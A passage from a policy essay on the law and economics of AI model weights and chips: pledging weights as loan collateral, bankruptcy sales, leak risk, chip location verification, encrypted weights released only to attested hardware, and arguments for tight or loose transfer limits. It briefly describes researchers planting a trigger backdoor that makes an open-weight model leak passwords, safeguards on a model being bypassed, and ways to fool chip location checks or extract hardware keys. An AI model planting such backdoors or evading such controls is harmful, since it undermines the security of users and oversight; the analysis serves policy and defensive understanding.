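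A negative pledge, in which the borrower promises not to pledge its weights to anyone else, gives a lender the least protection. Lenders to young technology companies sometimes accept one, and take security over the company's other assets, when the founders refuse to pledge its intellectual property. If the borrower breaks the promise and pledges the weights to a second lender, the first lender can demand repayment, but the second normally keeps its security. The promise also does not stop the borrower from publishing its weights or licensing them widely, so the lender should ask for separate promises on both.

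### When the developer goes bankrupt

A bankruptcy filing stops the lender from foreclosing, and the start-up's rights in its weights become part of the estate, the pool of property available to creditors. The lender can ask the court for protection, such as regular payments, against the falling value of its collateral. On the figures above, a judge might refuse at first because the weights were worth $20 million more than the debt, but that margin would disappear in three and a half months.

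The estate can sell the weights free of the lender's claim if the court approves, and the claim then attaches to the sale proceeds. The lender can usually bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, so it could bid up to $40 million this way. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* cautions that the buyer gets no better title than the estate had. It adds that failing companies often cut security staff and spending, which makes it harder to show that they took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret.

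Privacy law may also restrict what the estate can sell. American bankruptcy law limits sales of personal information that would violate the company's privacy policy. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe sold its customers' data in 2025, the court held that state privacy laws still applied. The start-up's training scans clearly raise this problem, but its weights probably do not unless the model can reproduce details of particular patients.

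Licences to other companies' models are harder to sell. A bankrupt company can generally keep its favourable contracts and assign them to a buyer, even if they forbid assignment. Section 365(c)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception when other law would excuse the licensor from dealing with anyone else, as federal law does for non-exclusive patent and copyright licences. Courts disagree on whether the exception also stops the bankrupt company from keeping a licence for itself:

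- Under the "hypothetical" test, the company cannot keep the licence without consent if the law would forbid assigning it, even if it has no plan to assign it. The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *Catapult Entertainment* (1999), and the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, follows it too.
- Under the "actual" test, the company can keep the licence if it will go on performing the contract itself. The First Circuit, which covers Boston, follows this approach.

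A company built on a licensed model might therefore survive bankruptcy without the developer's consent in Boston but need it in Delaware, where many large companies file. The developer could demand a much higher price for that consent.

Doubt about whether copyright covers weights may help the bankrupt licensee. If neither copyright nor patent law protects the model, the developer has to find another law that forbids assignment, because a clause in the licence is not enough. It could argue that a trade secret licence depends on trust in the particular recipient, which seems reasonable when a leak would destroy the secret. Developers usually license code along with the weights, and copyright in that code would strengthen their position.

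Section 365(n) protects the start-up's own customers. A bankrupt licensor can reject its contracts, but a licensee of its intellectual property can keep using that property if it keeps paying royalties. Intellectual property here includes trade secrets, so a hospital group that already has the secret weights on its servers could probably keep them. It could also enforce any exclusivity it had bought, but it could not compel the start-up to fix errors or supply new versions. An escrow agreement made alongside the licence remains enforceable, so the hospital group might still obtain code and instructions it had never received.

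Hospitals that only use the model over a network have few rights to retain. Section 365(n) may not cover an access service, and nobody has to keep the servers running for them. A buyer of the weights from the estate therefore needs to know how many customers already have a copy.

### Loans and sales so far

There is no public example of a lender foreclosing on model weights or of a bankruptcy court selling them as a distinct asset. No publicly reported loan appears to rely mainly on weights. xAI's 2025 lenders, for example, wanted the right to take over and rent out a data centre. Loans secured on all of a technology company's assets probably already include weights, even if the bank did not consider what it would do with them.

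Few AI companies have gone bankrupt, according to *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026). The best-known case is Builder.ai, which sold AI-assisted software development and whose American business filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025. The case mainly concerned allegations of fraud, including that human programmers had done work the company attributed to AI. Chafetz and colleagues conclude from it that bankruptcy lawyers should bring in technical experts early to check that a company's AI is genuine and that the company owns and controls it. Baker Donelson notes that the case settled little about how courts will treat weights.

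The closest recent sale involved training data. In August 2026 Google won an auction for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines with a bid of $10 million, according to Patterson Belknap's *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies*. The auction shows that a company will pay a bankrupt estate for an asset that, like weights, is easy to copy. It is weaker evidence of the price of weights, because weights, unlike old emails and chat logs, can become obsolete when a competitor publishes a better model.

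## Whether limits on transfer can hold when weights can be copied

Confidentiality clauses, export licences and pledges all face the same objection when the asset is a weights file. A sceptic could put it in four steps:

1. Copying weights costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original.
2. A limit on transfer therefore works only if it stops the first unauthorised copy.
3. Over time, somebody who holds the file will leak it, lose it to a thief or publish it.
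4. Limits on transferring weights therefore fail.

This argument holds for weights that a developer has already published, which both the American export rules and the Chinese draft exempt. It is less convincing for private weights, because a single thief with a copy does less damage than a public release, and the weights may need to stay secret for only a year or two.

### What a thief can do with the file

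Suppose someone steals a private model as large as Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes. The weights alone would fill 20 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the thief would probably use three servers with eight chips each. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, those servers cost 48 dollars an hour, or about 35,000 dollars a month. They provide about 380,000 TPP, roughly 3 per cent of the limit in the November data-centre rule. Hardware is therefore no great obstacle to a criminal who wants to run one copy to search for software flaws.

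A legal limit on transfer matters more to a thief who wants to compete with the developer, because serving millions of users takes thousands of chips. The thief would have to rent them from cloud companies, which can trace the customer and have reasons to avoid a lawsuit.

Lawful businesses also have reasons to avoid stolen weights. A hospital that ran a leaked model would risk a trade secret claim once the developer notified it of the theft, and would have nobody to fix the model when it failed. Hospitals, banks and large companies supply much of a developer's income, so their caution preserves much of the model's commercial value after a leak. That caution does not extend to hobbyists, who kept sharing LLaMA after Meta's copyright notice. The developer's trade secret claim also weakens as the weights spread.

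An intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep the file to itself, since publishing it would reveal the theft and help other states. The developer might therefore lose no sales. But if the government restricted the model to keep it from that state, a single stolen copy means the restriction has failed completely.

### How long a secret has to last

*Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes 262 security controls against 31 kinds of attack that RAND's researchers consider highly feasible. They think a developer could introduce the controls within six to twelve months. The controls are aimed at organised criminals and insiders, so a developer that adopted all of them might still lose its weights to a determined foreign government.

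Suppose that each holder of a model's weights has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in any year, independently of the others. If only the developer holds the weights, the chance of a leak within two years is about 2 per cent. If 30 companies hold copies, it is about 45 per cent within two years and 95 per cent within ten. Under these assumptions, limits on transfer cannot prevent a leak indefinitely, but they can delay it by reducing the number of holders.

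The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, and some customers are more careless than others. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a quantized copy of an unpublished model, as Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged.

For commercial purposes, two years may be long enough. If the price of the medical model described earlier kept halving every six months, its weights would fall from $60 million to $3.75 million in two years, and a leak would then cost the developer little. A model's danger may not fall at the same rate. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as programmers fix them, but one that could help make a biological weapon might be nearly as dangerous after ten years, so delaying its leak is a much poorer substitute for keeping it secret.

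### Chips can be seized, but their use can be rented

A limit on chips can still help after some have been diverted, because each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power. Seizing the thousandth one is still useful. But the limit is weakened because a chip can serve a prohibited customer without moving. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, with no difference in its location.

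An operator can cut off a customer's access to compute within minutes, whereas nobody can cut off access to a leaked file, but the customer can keep any weights it has already trained. If a Malaysian operator unlawfully rented 5,000 H100s to a Shanghai developer for six months, the chips could theoretically perform up to 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that would still exceed the largest Chinese training run that ChinaTalk described. Closing the account in the seventh month would stop further training, but the developer would still have the model.

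Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will get around any single point of control, citing a growing grey market, gaps in enforcement and more efficient algorithms. That is probably true of each control alone, but the controls may still have some effect, since Chinese developers still have less computing power than their American competitors.

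### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling would be harder if exporters could locate their chips after selling them. In one method, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the landmark times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply received within one millisecond of the number being sent must have come from within about 100 kilometres.

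Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Timing replies is therefore harder to fool than GPS, though less precise, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank paper. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not always from Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia.

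CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* recommends these timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspecting every site would cost more as the number of chips grows. The researchers expect the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warn that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. For example, a smuggler who extracted a chip's key could have a computer in Singapore answer in the chip's place. A chip that stays offline gives no reading, though that would be a reason to send an inspector. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that BIS has few inspectors.

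American law does not yet require location checks, but the Chip Security Act, which is due to go into the defence bill, could. Eastland says negotiators have changed it little. Under the version that a House committee approved in March, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country.

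Tracking is not the only possible mechanism. The committee's list also includes on-site audits, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted certificates from American companies that still controlled their chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the text requires audits to be "periodic", so an operator might know when inspectors were coming and move the chips first. The Commerce Department could avoid this by ordering surprise visits. As worded, the bill also seems to leave out chips already abroad until somebody resells them, moves them or puts them to a new use that counts as a transfer.

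On 30 November, Nvidia said it would contractually require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). In March, an industry association that includes Nvidia had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

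Nvidia has given no start date for its requirement, which binds only the customers who accept it. A company that buys used H100s from a neocloud has therefore not agreed to it, and Nvidia's patent rights ended with the first sale. CSET would prefer an independent body to run the checks, because a chipmaker has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own customers. Foreign governments may also object. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely, and Nvidia denied that they had any back door.

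### Weights that open only on approved hardware

Since no one can track every copy of a file, engineers have tried to encrypt the weights and control the key. Someone who copies encrypted weights can't run them without the key. But a customer who receives the key can decrypt the weights and keep the decrypted copy.

Confidential computing tries to prevent this. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* defines it, as the industry does, as protecting data while a program is using it. The processor runs the program inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the machine's operator should not be able to read. In remote attestation, the processor calculates a digital fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the signature to learn which program the machine is running.

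OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. Suppose a developer wants to let a London bank run a private model on the bank's own servers. The standard would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a manifest, a file that identifies them and lists the measurements of the programs allowed to open them. The developer and a custodian, which looks after the key, both sign it.
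2. The bank downloads the encrypted weights and starts an approved program inside the protected environment.
3. The program asks the custodian's server, called the key broker, for a random value that works only once.
4. The bank's processor signs a statement containing that value, the program's measurement and a temporary public key made for this launch. The manifest may require similar evidence from the graphics chip.
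5. The broker checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, confirms that nobody has revoked them and that the statement is new, and compares the measurement with the list.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this launch of the program can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
7. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory. It has to renew its permission at set intervals, and must stop and erase the key if the permission lapses.

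The bank could copy the encrypted file to a hundred other servers but could not run it on any of them. When the licence ended, the developer could refuse to renew the permission instead of relying on the bank's word that it had deleted the file.

This makes the bank dependent on a server that somebody else runs. Nvidia's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, a guide to running models this way, explains that changes to relevant software can change the attestation evidence and so the decision to release the key. A routine security update could therefore stop the model until the developer approved the new version.

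### What the public demonstration did not prove

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes running a publicly downloadable demonstration of the broker. It runs the broker and the bank's program inside one ordinary program on one computer, with artificial processor evidence and a placeholder key. The broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, which shows that it follows its list of approved measurements. The demonstration loads no weights and uses no protected hardware, so it cannot show that an operator would be unable to read the weights.

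The 91 accompanying tests all passed, but they also use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check on the graphics chip. Siddique calls them a self-test, not independent certification. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. That is better evidence, but it comes from the company that designed the standard, and a successful exchange does not show how well the system would withstand an attack.

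Even a perfect implementation would leave gaps. Siddique points out that a measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, so an approved program with a function for exporting weights can still export them. The bank can also collect the model's answers and use them to train another model.

The most serious problem is that the bank owns the machine. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine processor or from an attacker who has extracted the processor's key. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they extracted such keys from Intel and AMD systems by connecting a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. A regulated bank is unlikely to try this, but a hostile government that had bought the server through an intermediary might.

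The standard lets a developer control a customer's copy, but it does not help a buyer or lender that wants exclusive control of the weights, because the developer's original existed unencrypted before anyone wrote a manifest.

### Why the law forbids some sales

Property law normally lets owners sell what they own. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways of protecting a legal entitlement. Under a property rule, such as the rule against stealing servers, anyone who wants the entitlement must pay a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage it but must then pay an amount that a court sets. A licensee that leaks weights and pays damages has faced something like a liability rule. Under an inalienability rule, the owner may not sell the entitlement even to a willing buyer. An export ban makes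 an asset inalienable to certain buyers.

One economic reason for forbidding a sale is that it can harm other people. A landowner who sells to a polluter injures the neighbours. In theory the neighbours could pay the owner not to sell, but if there are many of them, each will hope that the others pay. The same reasoning applies well to the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities. The potential victims include every hospital and electricity company with vulnerable software, and they cannot all bargain with the developer. Letting victims sue for damages is a poor alternative, because they may never learn which model the attacker used, and the losses could exceed anything the developer could pay.

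The argument is less direct for chips. Selling an H100 to a Shanghai company harms nobody until someone uses it to cause harm, so a ban on that use would be more precise. Governments restrict the sale because they cannot see what a foreign buyer does with the chip. If the operator will cooperate, a rule on who may use the chips, such as the November limit of 12 million TPP, serves the purpose better than restricting the sale.

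Susan Rose-Ackerman developed the theory in *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985), which separates restrictions on who may hold a thing, on what the holder must or must not do with it, and on whether the holder may sell it or only give it away. Many countries let people donate a kidney but not sell one. China's draft similarly distinguishes publishing weights from selling them. The ban on selling kidneys addresses the effect of payment on poor donors. That reason does not carry over to dangerous models, because payment makes no difference to their victims.

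Rose-Ackerman also discussed restrictions that solve a coordination problem. American homestead laws gave settlers land only if they lived on it, partly because each settler benefited from having neighbours. AI developers may face a comparable problem. Each might be willing to withhold a dangerous model if the others did, but one that withholds its model while a competitor publishes a similar one loses customers without making anyone safer. A government can impose restraint on every developer in its own country but not on those elsewhere, and the leading developers are divided between the United States and China.

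Other traditional reasons for restricting transfers have little to do with companies trading files or servers. Calabresi and Melamed considered moral objections, such as those to selling oneself into slavery, and the aim of protecting people from their own bad decisions.

Courts are more suspicious when a seller restricts resale for its own benefit. In the *Lexmark* case, the US Supreme Court drew on Lord Coke's 1628 statement that a restriction on reselling goods after their sale was void. That suspicion could apply to a licence that bars competitors but not to an export control, though an export control can also enrich the companies it leaves in the market.

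### Arguments for tight limits

The main argument for tight limits is that a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back weights it has published. Microsoft and Nvidia accept in a joint paper that a provider can no longer enforce its safeguards on every copy once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). People can also alter the copies. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to plant a back door in one of Alibaba's open-weight models, which then leaked a project's passwords and keys when triggered. A cryptographic signature lets users check that they have the original file, but does not protect those who do not check.

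The reply, which Anthropic made about Fable 5, is that only the danger a model adds beyond published models counts. This works for a model that is merely competitive with the best published one, but not for a model that is well ahead, where the question is how long the lead will last.

A second reason to restrict transfers is that criminals can remove a model's safeguards once they have the weights. Supporters of looser rules answer that the model's abilities also help defenders find flaws first. A developer can address both concerns by selling access while keeping the weights, since it can then watch for abuse and close accounts. Safeguards on access can still be bypassed, as Fable 5's were, but the developer can repair them for every user at once.

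American officials and members of Congress most often justify these limits by citing rivalry between states. Limits on chips slow a rival's training, and limits on weights prevent it from getting a trained model without paying to train it. However, a rival government that wants the weights will try to steal them, and a licence requirement does not prevent theft. Rules on how developers guard their weights would probably protect them better than rules on whom they may sell to. Limits on chips are harder to replace, since a country cannot get more servers by copying one.

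### Arguments for loose limits

Broad limits hurt allies. Vidyanand Choudhary, a professor of information systems, argues in *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (TheBlaze, 2026) that foreign companies will not build on American technology if Washington can cut them off without warning. He proposes stricter licensing for transactions that hand over more lasting capability. Sending weights abroad would face the strictest rules, while ordinary use of a monitored service would usually need no permission. He also wants licensing deadlines, appeals and protection for companies that check their customers in good faith.

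The June order against Anthropic supports his concern, since it treated a Canadian engineer the same way as a Russian intelligence officer. But friendly countries are also where smugglers and restricted customers look for chips, so an exception for allies works only if officials check who owns and uses each data centre. This risk is a reason to attach conditions to the exception rather than reject it.

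Outside researchers also need weights to examine a model's internal workings and test how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Without the weights, they must rely on the developer's account. Developers could let researchers work on the weights in a protected environment without releasing the file, but they would still choose who got in, and they have little reason to invite their harshest critics. Independent researchers would be better protected if a regulator or research council made that choice.

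Open weights also increase competition. When several companies can host the same model, customers can choose the cheapest host and switch if it fails. A ban on publishing weights would favour the companies that already sell access to the strongest models, and they may recommend a ban for that reason. Tight limits can still be justified if the danger is serious, but a government that imposed them could also require developers to sell access on fair terms, so that the limits didn't shield their prices from competition.

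The most troubling consequence of tight limits is the power they would give to whoever controls access. If only three companies could hold the strongest weights, their directors could decide who benefits from them, and a government could put pressure on all three at once. The Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026 when it chose the organisations that could use Mythos 5. Publishing the weights would make such control much harder, but running a large model for millions of people would still require chips that relatively few companies own. Publication would also give the model to people who intend harm. Legislatures could instead limit the power by requiring officials to give reasons, setting deadlines and letting courts review refusals. However, the American export statute currently exempts most of these decisions from ordinary judicial review.
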